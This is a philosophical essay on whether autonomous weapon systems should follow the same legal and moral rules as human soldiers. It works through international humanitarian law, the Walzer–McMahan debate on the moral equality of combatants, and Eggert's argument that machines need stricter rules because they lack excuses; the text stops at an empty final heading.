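# Should autonomous weapons follow the same rules as human soldiers?

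## The question, and the rules soldiers fight under

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This is essentially the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. The weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it fires when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of a kind of target, such as a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

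This definition doesn't require artificial intelligence, and it covers weapons that armed forces have had for decades. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, describes two that arguably qualify. The Israeli Harpy is a cruise missile that loiters until it detects a certain type of radar, then destroys it. Close-in weapon systems protect ships and bases from incoming missiles and aircraft. A human operator normally picks out each threat, but if too many arrive at once, the operator can turn on an automatic mode in which the computer targets and fires, and can stop it with an override switch. The ICRC reports that, apart from mines, militaries still typically use AWS against objects like these, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always with a person supervising, but that these limits are loosening.

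Someone has to decide in advance what an autonomous weapon may fire at. The usual answer is whatever a soldier in its place may fire at. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, demanded that autonomous weapons obey the same laws as humans or stay off the battlefield. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he reasons that armies train their troops to follow the laws of war partly because breaches lead to war-crimes charges, affect morale and stir up the local population, and that the same reasons apply to their robots.

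In *Handle With Care*, the philosopher Linda Eggert (2022) quotes Arkin's demand and disputes it. She argues that even a machine that never broke the law could kill wrongfully on a massive scale. In later work she asks more generally whether an AWS should be made to follow the rules that human combatants have to follow in war. She calls this match between the machine's rules and the soldier's "narrow alignment". It is narrow because it compares a system built for one task with a human doing that task, and leaves aside the larger worry about whether a future superintelligence would share human values. She rejects narrow alignment, arguing that the soldier's rules make allowances for human beings that a machine does not need.

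### What the law asks of a soldier

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. It consists of the Geneva Conventions, their Additional Protocols, some other treaties and custom, and it binds both sides equally, whatever their cause. Arguments about AWS mostly concern three of its principles: distinction, proportionality and precautions. All three appear in Additional Protocol I of 1977. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a defence of AWS under existing law, goes through the relevant articles.

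Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. They may attack an enemy tank, for example, but not the bulldozer on the building site next to it.

People can gain or lose protection, though. A civilian loses it while directly participating in hostilities. In an example from the ICRC, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them commits an ordinary crime and stays protected, but if the aim is to help the enemy, the theft is direct participation and soldiers may attack the thief. A combatant gains protection when he becomes *hors de combat* (out of the fight), meaning that he is in enemy hands, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too badly wounded or sick to defend himself. He keeps it only while he commits no hostile acts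 and does not try to escape.

Objects can change status too. A tank is a military objective by nature, while a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front is one only by use, and only while the army uses it that way. In cases of doubt, Additional Protocol I presumes that people, and objects that normally serve civilian purposes, are civilian.

Proportionality covers civilians whom an attacker does not target but expects to harm. It prohibits an attack if the expected harm to them would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of a pilot who bombs a munitions factory and foresees that the blast will kill some people living nearby. The principle prohibits the raid only if those deaths would be excessive relative to the military advantage of destroying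 the factory. There is no formula for weighing the two, and Eggert notes that the word "excessive" leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

Attackers must take precautions before they strike. Article 57 requires "constant care" to spare civilians. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or minimize it. If a commander can hit a column of tanks either in a village at noon or on an empty road an hour later, and loses nothing by waiting, he has to wait.

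### Two machines at a bridge

Suppose one country has invaded another, and each has posted an AWS at the same bridge to stop enemy soldiers. Five people approach. The first is a soldier in the invading army who knows the war is unjust and fights willingly. The second is a conscript in the same army, whose government has convinced him that he is going to free people from a murderous regime. The third is a soldier defending the invaded country. The fourth is a civilian driving a truck full of ammunition. The fifth is a child with a toy gun.

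IHL gives these answers, provided that none of the soldiers is surrendering or out of the fight:

| Who approaches | The invaded country's machine | The invader's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Willing invader | May attack | Own side, no target |
| Deceived conscript | May attack | Own side, no target |
| Defender | Own side, no target | May attack |
| Civilian driving ammunition | Disputed, if the load is for the invader | Disputed, if the load is for the defenders |
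| Child with a toy gun | May not attack | May not attack |

Under the law, whether a soldier may be attacked depends on which army he belongs to and whether he is still in the fight, regardless of whether his country started the war or what he believes about it. The willing invader and the deceived conscript are therefore treated the same, and the law permits the invader's machine to kill the defender as much as it permits the defender's machine to kill either of them.

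While the truck carries ammunition to troops, it looks like a military objective by use, for the same reason as the borrowed vehicle that takes soldiers to the front. The driver is a harder case because he is a civilian, and lawyers disagree about whether his driving amounts to direct participation in hostilities. One can see him as part of the fighting, since the guns would run out of ammunition without him, or as a supplier, much like the worker who packed the shells. How close he is to the front presumably matters.

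If he is participating, the opposing machine may aim at him, and his death does not count as civilian harm. If he isn't, the machine may still be allowed to hit the truck, but his death must be weighed as civilian harm, and whoever deployed the machine must take precautions to protect him.

The law on the child is clear, and the difficulty is recognizing the child. Eggert remarks that a child waving a toy gun might look the same to a robot as a combatant with a real one. In doubtful cases, the presumption of civilian status weighs against firing. Still, a soldier who kills the child through an honest and reasonable mistake may not have broken the law. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* cites the "Rendulic Rule", which comes from a war-crimes judgment known as the Hostages Case. Under that rule, a court judges those who plan, order or carry out an attack by the information reasonably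 available to them at the time.

"May attack" in the table is shorthand. On the ICRC's reading, the duties of IHL fall on the people who use the weapon, and before switching it on they have to judge whether every strike it might make would be lawful.

The table also assumes that a machine can tell these five people apart. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which an AWS could be used against people without a significant risk of breaking the law. To a sensor, for example, a soldier laying down his rifle to surrender may look much like one about to shoulder it. *Bombs, Bots* is more confident, at least for wars in which both sides wear uniform. It says that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that they can reliably recognise established gestures of surrender, such as laying down arms and raising the hands. Leveringhaus doubts that a machine could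 ever judge who is a combatant, but assumes for the sake of argument that it can, because otherwise the moral question would not arise. The bridge example requires the same assumption.

### Lawful, justified, excused

The table covers only what is lawful. An act is justified when it is morally permissible, or even required, given the facts. An excused act is still wrong, but some fact about the person who did it, such as duress or ignorance, removes or reduces the blame.

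Say the willing invader shoots the defender. The shot is lawful. By the standards of ordinary life it has no justification, since the defender is only resisting an aggressor, and it has no excuse either, because the invader knows what he is taking part in. Now let the conscript fire the same shot. It is exactly as lawful and, by the same standards, exactly as unjustified. But he has been lied to, and that counts in his favour. Eggert's real example is the Russian soldiers who were duped into thinking that they would liberate Ukrainians from "fascist monsters". (Some philosophers deny that ordinary standards apply here at all, and hold that soldiers on both sides have the same moral permission to kill each other.)

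A soldier can also have an excuse for a crime. If an officer holds a pistol to a soldier's head and orders him to shoot a prisoner, the soldier who obeys has broken the law and done something terrible, but most people would still blame him less than a soldier who volunteered to do it.

Proportionality also shows the gap between law and morality. The law weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, regardless of what the advantage is for. Eggert points out that Russian forces can therefore legally kill Ukrainian civilians if the deaths are unintended, necessary and proportionate to a Russian gain. She calls this morally absurd, since no harm is proportionate to an unjust goal. Yet she does not want to change the legal rules for soldiers. It is often hard to establish which side is in the right, and soldiers in battle can rarely work out who has kept a moral right not to be killed. She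 also thinks it would be unfair to forbid blameless people from defending their lives.

A person is liable to a harm when, through his own conduct, he has lost the right not to suffer it. This is narrower than deserving it. Someone can think the defender may shoot the willing invader without thinking the invader deserves to die, and if the invader throws down his rifle, the reason for shooting him goes too. A killing can also be justified when the victim is not liable. If bombing the munitions factory is justified, it is because the bombing prevents something much worse, even though it overrides the rights of the people killed next door, who did nothing to lose them.

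Leveringhaus describes a tradition in moral philosophy based on liability, in which killing is permissible if the target is morally and/or causally responsible for an unjust threat. The "and/or" makes a large difference to the conscript, who is certainly part of the cause of an unjust threat. If causal responsibility is enough, he is not wronged when the invaded country's machine kills him. If moral responsibility is also required, whether he is wronged depends on what he could have known and what would have happened to him had he refused to fight.

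The driver's moral status could differ from his legal status. If he is knowingly supplying the invader, he may be morally liable even on a reading of IHL that protects him as a civilian. On this view, neither the defender nor the child is liable to any harm, although the law allows the invader's machine to kill the defender.

### What "the same rules" can mean

"The same rules as human soldiers" can mean the same law, as Arkin demands. At the bridge, each machine would then use its own column of the table, and the invader's machine would not break the law by killing the defender.

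"The same rules" can also mean the same moral principles, which is a different demand because soldiers are subject to moral principles that IHL does not enforce. If the willing invader does wrong when he shoots the defender, then a machine held to the soldier's morality would have to hold its fire where the law lets it shoot. It would follow stricter rules than IHL while meeting the same moral standard as the soldier. People who argue about AWS shift between these two meanings rather easily. Eggert's point that IHL permits wrongful killing is a good reason not to treat legal compliance as proof that a machine acts permissibly. But it doesn't show that a machine needs different moral principles from a soldier, since the killing was also wrong when the soldier did it. Showing that would take a further argument about what human beings may do and machines may not.

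The phrase can also mean the same level of performance, measured by how often a machine breaks its rules. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* asks in one place that an AWS recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a human combatant could in a similar situation. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin wants robots to follow existing law better than soldiers do, though he does not expect them to be perfect. If trained soldiers at the bridge would mistake the toy gun for a real one once in a hundred times, a machine that did so equally often would match them but fall short of Arkin's goal.

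## Whether war has moral rules of its own

An AWS can follow the same moral principles as a soldier only if someone knows what those principles are, and philosophers disagree about a basic one. The law lets the invading soldier at the bridge shoot the defender. Whether shooting him is also morally permissible depends on whether war has moral principles of its own. Exceptionalists think it does, and that these principles do not hold in ordinary life. Reductivists think the same principles govern killing in war and killing anywhere else, so an invader needs the same sort of justification as anyone who walks into a stranger's house with a gun.

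The political theorist Michael Walzer gave the best-known modern defence of the invader's permission in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). The philosopher Jeff McMahan set out the main case against it in *The Ethics of Killing in War* (2004), and expanded that case in his book *Killing in War* (2009). Opinion has since moved a long way towards McMahan's view. In *Crying Havoc and (Re)Claiming Rights*, Hedahl (2023) describes it as at least a serious rival to the traditional view among theorists, and perhaps the dominant one.

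### Losing one's rights by posing a threat

Walzer begins with individuals rather than states. Everyone has a right to life and liberty, and killing someone violates that right unless he has lost it or given it up through his own actions. In Walzer's view, soldiers may kill each other because they lose this right by fighting. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, finds two versions of this argument in Walzer's book. In one, a person who threatens my life cuts himself off from our common humanity and so becomes a legitimate target. In the other, a soldier has allowed his state to make him into a dangerous man, and so surrenders his rights.

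The soldier's cause plays no part in either version. In this tradition "innocent" means harmless, the opposite of the Latin *nocentes*, those who injure, and a man can stop being harmless without doing anything wrong. The defender at the bridge has committed no crime, but he has a rifle and will use it, so on Walzer's view he may be attacked just as the willing invader and the deceived conscript may be. The same idea explains why soldiers may not aim at civilians who pose no threat, since those civilians keep their rights.

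The result is the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same permission to kill each other, whether or not their cause is just. McMahan points out that someone who accepts this doctrine can still condemn a soldier for killing out of hatred, provided they would condemn it on either side. They only have to deny that a war's injustice is by itself a reason to think that a soldier acts wrongly in it. The doctrine may also be newer than people assume, since Reichberg (2013) argues in *The Moral Equality of Combatants* that the traditional just war theorists never expressly developed it.

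Walzer does not believe that a threat always has this effect. In his example, a bank robber shoots a guard who is reaching for his gun. The robber is guilty of murder and cannot plead self-defence, because he had no right to rob the bank. Walzer also accepts that aggression is a crime, so he needs to explain why an invading soldier who kills a defender is not guilty of murder as the robber is.

Walzer offers several reasons for treating soldiers differently from a bank robber. The robber did not have to rob the bank, but a soldier has little choice once his state has ordered him to fight, lied to him about the reasons and told him it is his patriotic duty. Soldiers on both sides tend to fight for similar motives, such as loyalty and trust in their leaders, so it would be hypocritical of either side to blame the other for them. War also has rules, unlike robbery. In later work Walzer adds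 that soldiers act as members of a collective, which makes them open to attack whatever each of them does individually.

### Why a threat may not be enough

McMahan starts with a villain who attacks you without justification or excuse and will kill you unless you hit back. When you hit back, you threaten his life. If posing a threat were enough to forfeit the right to life, he could then kill you in legitimate self-defence. Hobbes accepted this, but almost nobody does today. The defender at the bridge is in your position. He threatens the invaders only because they have invaded, and it's hard to see what he has done to lose any right.

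Walzer agrees about bank robbers, so the disagreement is over whether war is different. McMahan thinks Walzer exaggerates how little choice soldiers have, but his main reply is that coercion and deception are excuses. They may clear the conscript of blame for shooting the defender, but they don't show that the defender had lost his right to life.

Some philosophers hold that an act is permissible if the agent reasonably believes something that would justify it, even when the belief is false. On this view, the conscript's ignorance could justify his fighting and not merely excuse it. McMahan doesn't try to refute the principle, but argues that it would cover only soldiers whose belief in their cause is reasonable, who he thinks are a minority. Wars are rarely just on both sides and are sometimes unjust on both, so most soldiers in history have probably fought for an unjust cause. Given those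 odds, someone about to kill strangers has strong reason to check whether his cause is just. The principle would also justify, and not merely excuse, a pilot who bombs a children's hospital that he reasonably believes is a munitions store.

The existence of rules in war does little to show that war has its own morality either, because people can follow rules while doing something they should not be doing at all. McMahan repeats a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose mother met bandits on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of a traveller's property, so they let her choose whether to lose her engagement ring or her wedding ring. Their rule made the robbery less bad, but they still should not have robbed her.

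McMahan takes an argument from institutions more seriously. Courts and armies do valuable work only if their members carry out decisions they disagree with. A judge may therefore have to apply a law he thinks unjust, and perhaps a soldier may have to fight in a war he thinks unjust. But this argument could justify only soldiers who serve legitimate institutions, and even those institutions can't make every act permissible. An official may not execute a person he knows to be innocent, however much the legal system depends on officials doing their jobs. McMahan thinks that killing people who are defending their country against aggression is impermissible in the same way. If a country's institutions go wrong, those who run them and benefit from them should suffer the consequences, rather than the people it attacks.

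Walzer's criterion also has trouble with surprise attacks that start a war. Suppose the invaded country's soldiers are asleep in barracks, deployed only for defence and with no plans to attack anyone. They threaten nobody, so by Walzer's criterion they still have their rights and the attack wrongs them. One could reply that they are a threat because they would fight if attacked, but the same is true of every civilian who would fight. The criterion also seems to imply that an invader who wrongs these soldiers by attacking them in their beds does not wrong them by shooting them an hour later, once they have reached for their rifles.

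McMahan proposes that people are liable to attack when they are morally responsible for an *unjust* threat, rather than when they pose a threat. He gives the example of a villain who has drugged a woman and fitted her with a brain implant that forces her to hunt you down. You go to the villain for help, but he is bedridden, on a respirator, and unable to call her off. As she approaches, you can shoot her or escape in his car, which will run only on the battery that powers his respirator. McMahan argues that if you must kill one of them to live, it should be the villain, because he, not the woman, is responsible for the threat she poses, even though he can no longer hurt anyone.

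McMahan thinks a person can be responsible for a threat without being to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) discusses his case of a careful driver who loses control of her well-maintained car and is about to kill someone. In McMahan's view, because she chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk, the person in her path may blow up the car, killing her. The deceived conscript is responsible in at least this minimal sense, so he is liable to attack. But his excuses reduce his liability, so the defenders should use more restraint against him than against the willing invader.

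Lazar thinks the most telling argument against equality is a shorter one that needs no theory of liability. Everyone in this debate accepts that a soldier who foreseeably kills bystanders needs some good to weigh against their deaths, and victory in an unjust war is not a good. Lazar gives the example of Daesh (Islamic State) capturing Mosul, which was not worth any innocent deaths. Since wars almost always kill some bystanders, soldiers on the unjust side will fail the proportionality test even if they aim only at soldiers. Eggert's objection to the law on Russian attacks in Ukraine is a specific case of this argument.

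McMahan allows one exception. If soldiers on the just side start massacring civilians to force a surrender, soldiers on the unjust side may use force to stop them, unless they could stop the massacre by surrendering. Hardly any unjust war could consist of acts like that.

### Whether soldiers can be judged one by one

Walzer replied in 2006 that McMahan had described what individual responsibility in war would be like if war were a peacetime activity. He did not dispute McMahan's description of ordinary life, but argued that war coerces people and lumps them together, so that nobody in it can pay proper attention to each person's moral standing.

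McMahan had said that in the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces could do whatever was necessary to stop Iraq's Republican Guard, who were well-paid volunteers, but may have had to take greater risks to spare frightened conscripts. Walzer responded by imagining American troops about to turn the flank of a Guard division when conscript units rush in to protect it. He asked whether an officer was supposed to tell his men to fight gently on one side of the field and harshly on the other. Some guardsmen had surely joined because they could not refuse, he argued, and some conscripts must have been enthusiastic, so McMahan was also sorting people into groups, just smaller ones.

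McMahan answered that a soldier's unit is only evidence of his moral status. Soldiers have to act on reasonable presumptions, which can differ from one enemy to another. He imagined a commander facing children whom an armed group had abducted, drugged and sent into battle. The commander says that the children are as dangerous as adults but barely responsible for their actions, and that his troops should take extra risks to capture them or drive them back. McMahan suspected that troops would respect an officer who said this.

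He has the stronger argument here, at least about defenders. Walzer shows that soldiers in battle can seldom act on differences in responsibility among their enemies. But an invading soldier can tell that he should not shoot at any of the defenders if he knows that his country should not be at war, and he can think about that before he reaches the battlefield. Walzer's example of the flank is also less of a problem for a machine than for an officer, because an operator could give an AWS one firing threshold for Guard vehicles and another for conscript vehicles, if its sensors could tell them apart.

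Lazar (2010) raises a more damaging objection in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*. He asks how much responsibility makes a person liable to lethal force. If a little is enough, nearly every soldier on the unjust side is liable, but so are many civilians. Voters and taxpayers contribute to the war, and a maths teacher contributes in a small way if a former pupil needs trigonometry to aim a gun. If a lot is required, these civilians are not liable, but neither are many soldiers, and a country could hardly defend itself without killing people who are not liable.

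Lazar argues that many soldiers contribute little. He cites the American officer S.L.A. Marshall, who claimed that only 15 to 25 per cent of Allied soldiers in the Second World War who could have fired their weapons did so. Others have criticized Marshall's methods, though Lazar thinks further work supports the basic finding. A Nimitz-class aircraft carrier has a crew of more than 5,500 but only sixty to eighty aircraft, so most of the crew work in jobs such as cooking, repairs and supply. Many soldiers also have good excuses. Governments keep the relevant facts secret or lie about them, and we cannot expect a nineteen-year-old to settle questions about just wars that experts disagree on. Iraqi conscripts in both Gulf Wars faced execution for desertion.

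In *Killing in War*, McMahan tries to protect civilians by requiring that force be proportionate to a person's degree of responsibility, which for most civilians is tiny. He adds that attacking them rarely achieves anything. He defends killing soldiers on the unjust side by arguing that the overwhelming majority are culpable to some degree, and that when the threat is grave enough, even a very slight difference in responsibility can decide who should bear the harm. Lazar objects that these answers are in tension, because if slight responsibility is enough to justify killing a ship's cook, it's hard to explain why it isn't enough to justify killing a civilian maths teacher.

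One way out is to accept that a just army may sometimes deliberately kill people who are not liable. Perhaps what these killings prevent can justify them, as it can justify the deaths near the munitions factory. In a comment on Lazar's later work, McMahan says he never restricted intentional killing in a just war to liable people. In *A Reply to McMahan*, Lazar answers that until recently McMahan had reserved such justifications for unusual catastrophes that just wars do not typically aim to avert. By 2017 Lazar was defending a similar view himself. He thinks that many soldiers on the unjust side keep their rights, but that killing innocent civilians is worse, partly because civilians are more likely to be innocent and partly because they are less able to protect themselves.

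If the deceived conscript is not liable, killing him with the defenders' machine wrongs him, even if repelling the invasion justifies it. None of this supports the invader's use of a machine, because Lazar finds McMahan's criticism of combatant equality persuasive and attacks only the theory that McMahan puts in its place. Lazar still thinks that soldiers fighting for an unjust cause should obey the rules of war, but to make their wrongdoing less bad.

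### Equality by agreement, and equality in law

Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman defend equal rules differently in *War by Agreement* (2019). They can accept that, without any agreements, the invader would wrong the defender by shooting him. But on their contractarian view, people's rights can change when they accept rules that are fair and benefit everyone. A state cannot defend itself if its army might not turn up, so states need soldiers who obey orders without first judging the cause. A rule that favoured the just side would be of little use because both sides would claim to be just. Everyone is therefore better off if soldiers may obey and if those on both sides are equally open to attack. A soldier who joins an army under these rules gives up his right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, and in return he is permitted to attack them.

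This explains how war could have rules of its own without the odd idea that a man forfeits his life by defending himself. Its weak point is the claim that the defender has agreed to anything. A householder who picks up a bat knows that the burglar may hit back, but has not given him permission to do so. Benbaji and Statman can reply that armies have a useful, publicly known practice between them, whereas householders and burglars do not. That seems plausible for a professional soldier who knew the rules when he enlisted, but less so for a conscript or someone who joined up because the invasion had begun that morning.

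McMahan (2011), in *Duty, Obedience, Desert, and Proportionality in War*, rejects the contractarian approach and argues that soldiers should disobey an order to fight in a war without a just cause. He had earlier responded to the related view that the rules of war are useful conventions. He argued that people may have good reason to keep a convention that limits the violence, but that it does not make fighting in an unjust war permissible, even though it covers such wars. Hedahl is more sympathetic to the moral equality of soldiers. Reductivists usually say that soldiers do not waive their rights and so can only forfeit them. Hedahl thinks they conclude this because they focus too narrowly on consent and neglect the other kinds of authority people have over their own rights. In his view, a soldier can be responsible for joining an unjust war and still be, in an important sense, the moral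 equal of the soldiers he fights.

If the contractarians are right, the permission to kill in war is limited by the agreement that grants it. They have in mind an agreement among states and human soldiers, which leaves open whether a contract between soldiers could cover a machine.

McMahan wants much the same laws of war as they do. He separates these laws, which are conventions for limiting war's savagery, from what he calls the "deep" morality of war. He thinks the laws must treat both sides alike, because most soldiers believe their cause is just and would claim any privilege reserved for the just side. He also opposes punishing soldiers merely for taking part in an unjust war. No court could give a whole army fair trials, the winners would use the trials for revenge, and soldiers who expected punishment would have a reason not to surrender.

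For similar reasons he would keep the legal ban on attacking civilians, even though he believes a few civilians are liable to attack. His example is the executives of the United Fruit Company, who persuaded the US government to organize a coup in Guatemala in 1954 and bore at least as much responsibility for it as the soldiers who carried it out. But it would be extremely dangerous to give people who are sure they are in the right a general permission to attack guilty civilians.

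Asking soldiers to obey rules that do not match the deep morality of war creates an obvious tension. Walzer argued that people accept limits in war only if they think the limits are morally right, not just useful. But McMahan points to the ban on poison gas, which armies mostly respect because everyone would be worse off without it. He admits he does not know what to say if soldiers would obey the conventions only because they mistook them for the deeper principles. A machine would not have this problem, because it would follow a useful rule without believing anything about it.

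### A just-cause condition for the machines at the bridge

If exceptionalism is true in the form that Walzer defends, the legal table for the bridge is also roughly the moral one. An AWS that follows the soldier's moral rules can then ignore who started the war. If reductivism is true, it cannot. Its rules would have to include a just-cause condition, under which it may attack enemy soldiers only if its side has a just cause for doing so. On McMahan's version of reductivism, the answers at the bridge would look like this:

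| Who approaches | The invaded country's machine | The invader's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Willing invader | May attack | Own side, no target |
| Deceived conscript | May attack, with more restraint | Own side, no target |
| Defender | Own side, no target | May not attack |
| Civilian driving ammunition | Perhaps liable, if he knowingly supplies the invader | May not attack, if he supplies the defenders |
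| Child with a toy gun | May not attack | May not attack |

The invader's machine has almost no legitimate targets. Even a strike that kills only soldiers and that a military lawyer would approve without hesitation wrongs the people it hits. The machine may fire in rare cases, such as to stop a defender from murdering prisoners, but otherwise it should not be at the bridge.

This is still narrow alignment, because the human invader should not shoot the defender either. Eggert relies on reductivism, but her case for holding machines to stricter rules also needs an argument about excuses.

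The condition would be difficult to build, because sensors can't detect whether a tank belongs to an aggressor or a defender. Someone would have to make a judgment about the war beforehand and enter it as a setting, or the machine would somehow have to make that judgment itself.

One setting for the whole war would not be enough. McMahan points out that a war can begin with a just cause and lose it, or be just overall and include unjust aims, so the requirement of just cause also applies to individual acts. Suppose the invaded country drives out the invader and then crosses the border to annex a province. Its machine, moved forward with the army, now faces soldiers defending their own homes. Someone would have to change the setting, probably during a national triumph, when few in the government would want to.

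It is also unclear what the machine should do when the justice of the cause is in doubt. McMahan (2007) argues in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants* that, for human soldiers, moral risk favours refusing to fight over obeying. Part of the case in his 2004 article is that people often mistake an unjust war for a just one but seldom the reverse, so soldiers who judged for themselves would stay out of many unjust wars and few just ones. That reasoning doesn't automatically apply to a machine. A system that refused whenever the evidence was disputed might often refuse in just wars, since an aggressor can easily create a dispute by faking a border incident. A country that relied on such a system would then lose its defence when it needed it most.

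### Who would install it

Ryan Tonkens argues in *Should autonomous robots be pacifists?* (2013) that if people build autonomous robots, they should not program them to kill human beings or take part in war. He reasons that people decide what values a robot has, so they are responsible for giving it warlike ones. Tonkens believes that people ought to be pacifists too, but says that most of his reasons do not depend on this. He argues that even if robots could obey the law and make war less inhumane in some respects, this would not make up for the harm that modern war does. He also defends a weaker conclusion, which allows automated warfare only if it is the most pacifist option available, people have seriously explored the alternatives, and they are also promoting peace in other ways.

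A pacifist machine would not need to know who started the war, which is a practical advantage over the just-cause condition. But it would let the willing invader cross the bridge, and anyone who thinks the defenders may shoot him will want to know why they may not use a machine to do it. Reductivism does not supply a reason, and McMahan's version permits killing in a just defence. Lazar's dilemma applies to human gunners and pilots as well as to an AWS, since none of them can find out how responsible each approaching soldier is, so it does not support Tonkens's position. Lazar would accept pacifism only if every attempt to justify killing in war failed.

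Both proposals would be hard to enforce against an aggressor. A government planning to invade its neighbour would not install a rule that stops its weapons from firing on the neighbour's soldiers. If a treaty forced it to install a just-cause condition, it would record its own cause as just, and its leaders might well believe that. The condition would mainly restrain governments that doubted their cause and admitted it, which are not the governments that most need restraining. Tonkens's rule could make the outcome worse, because a peaceful country that adopted it would give up its machines while the aggressor kept its own.

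Although this does not refute reductivism, since robbery is wrong even though bank robbers would not install a rule against it either, it limits what a just-cause rule could achieve in a weapon compared with the same rule in a soldier's conscience. McMahan hopes that if soldiers took the deep morality of war seriously, governments would find it harder to fight unjust wars, because they would have to persuade the people they send. The deceived conscript could still learn the truth on the way to the bridge and turn back, but the invader's machine will stop only if someone on the invader's side has programmed it to or switches it off.

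## The argument that machines need stricter rules because they have no excuses

Reductivism by itself implies the same rule for machines and soldiers. Eggert thinks the rules for machines should be stricter, because soldiers often have an excuse for killing people they should not kill, and machines never do.

She makes a legal version of the argument in *Handle With Care* and a moral version in a later paper, *Autonomised harming*. The legal version goes roughly like this:

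1. IHL permits some killings that are morally wrong. It lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers who have done nothing to lose their rights, and lets them kill civilians as a side effect of pursuing an unjust aim.
2. There are good reasons to permit soldiers these killings. Many of them act under duress or in ignorance, and it would be unfair to forbid blameless people to defend their lives.
3. These reasons do not apply to machines. A machine can be neither innocent nor culpable, and it does not experience the battlefield, so fear and confusion cannot make it harder for it to do the right thing.
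4. The law should not extend a permission to do wrong to an agent if the reasons for the permission do not apply to that agent.
5. So the law should not permit machines to carry out these killings.

Eggert does not state the fourth premise in these words, but her argument needs something like it, and it is plausible. If a factory lets its inspectors miss one faulty part in fifty because people get tired, it has no reason to let a scanner miss as many. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a commentary on Kevin Jon Heller's replies to critics of autonomous weapons, makes the related argument that IHL was designed around human capacities and limitations, so critics are right to doubt that these weapons can fit into it.

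The moral version is shorter:

1. Many soldiers have at least a partial excuse for harming innocent people, because duress or lack of information keeps them from working out who has a right not to be harmed.
2. An AWS cannot have an excuse, since nobody can blame it in the first place.
3. So an AWS may not do what a soldier would have an excuse for doing.
4. So the principles for an AWS must be considerably more restrictive than the principles for a soldier.

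Eggert calls this a "cursory sketch". She concludes that narrow alignment would make the machine's principles "unduly permissive".

Both versions rely on reductivism. If the invader does not wrong the defender by shooting him, the law permits far less wrongful killing than Eggert supposes. She accepts in a footnote that people who think war has its own morality may find the problem less troubling. Barry and Christie take a position in between in their chapter *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, arguing that soldiers on the two sides sometimes, but not always, have equal moral status. On a view like theirs, the first premise of the legal version would still be true but would cover fewer killings.

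### An excuse is not a permission

Suppose a nurse injects a patient with the wrong drug because the factory mixed up the labels. Nurses must give patients the right drug, and she broke that rule, but she has a complete excuse because the mix-up was not her fault. We would not normally say that the wrong label gave her a looser rule. If the hospital replaces her with an automatic pump, the same rule applies, and the only difference is that there is no point in excusing a pump.

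This is a problem for the moral version of Eggert's argument. The deceived conscript who shoots the defender can be excused only because he has done something wrong. Eggert writes that such killing must "remain impermissible" for an AWS, which seems right, but on her own view it was impermissible for the conscript too. A machine's lack of excuses therefore doesn't show that its rule is stricter than his.

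She could reply that reasonable ignorance makes an act permissible, not merely excusable. The conscript would then have a permission that a machine, which has no beliefs, would lack. But this reply conflicts with McMahan's *Killing in War*, which she cites on soldiers' excuses and which treats the conscript's ignorance as an excuse. It would also weaken her argument, because if ignorance were a justification, deceived soldiers would not be killing wrongly, and the law would permit less wrongful killing than her argument requires.

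Another footnote in *Autonomised harming* suggests a different reply. Eggert says we could describe humans and machines as subject to the same principles, which give them different permissions because they are different kinds of agent. She thinks the choice between this description and her own is "merely semantic". That may be true for some permissions, but an excused soldier has no permission to begin with, so the same principle forbids both him and the machine from firing.

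Her argument does work as a warning about what developers should copy. Soldiers' behaviour, and the way courts judge it, already include allowances for human weakness. Under the Rendulic Rule, for instance, a court judges an attack by the information reasonably available at the time. A developer who set a machine to fire in circumstances like those of mistaken shootings that courts had let pass would build in leniency meant for people under pressure. Developers should base the machine's rules on what soldiers ought to do, without the lapses that others have forgiven.

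The objection mostly doesn't apply to the legal version of the argument, because the law permits the killing rather than excusing it. An invading soldier who shoots a defender commits no crime for a court to excuse. If reductivism is true, the law here permits more than morality does, and it makes sense to ask whether the reasons for this extend to machines.

The legal version runs into difficulty because a person still has to activate the machine. The same deceived conscript might sit in a truck and switch on the invader's AWS instead of carrying a rifle. If his ignorance is a good reason for the law to let him shoot the defender, it seems an equally good reason to let him turn on the machine.

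Eggert considers the objection that autonomous weapons are "mere weapons", which people might deploy in the mistaken belief that their cause is just. She replies that a law can be right for human conduct without being right for "autonomized conduct", and that we must know what machines may justly do before we ask how people may justly use them. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* assumes instead that the principle of distinction regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. If it is right, the law has no separate machine conduct to govern, only the conduct of commanders and operators, who may well have excuses.

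Eggert could give a better reply by pointing out that most of the people who decide what an AWS will fire at are not on the battlefield. She says that battlefields are "hardly conducive to careful thought", but the engineers and lawyers who write a target profile may have months to think, in safety. If the law is lenient because soldiers decide in seconds and in fear, there is less reason for it to be lenient about a decision made without those pressures.

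This reply supports a stricter standard for mistakes made in haste, such as taking a toy gun for a real one. It gives less support to Eggert's main complaint, that soldiers may lawfully kill in an unjust war, because an engineer in the invading country may have believed the same lies as the conscript.

### Other reasons for treating both sides alike

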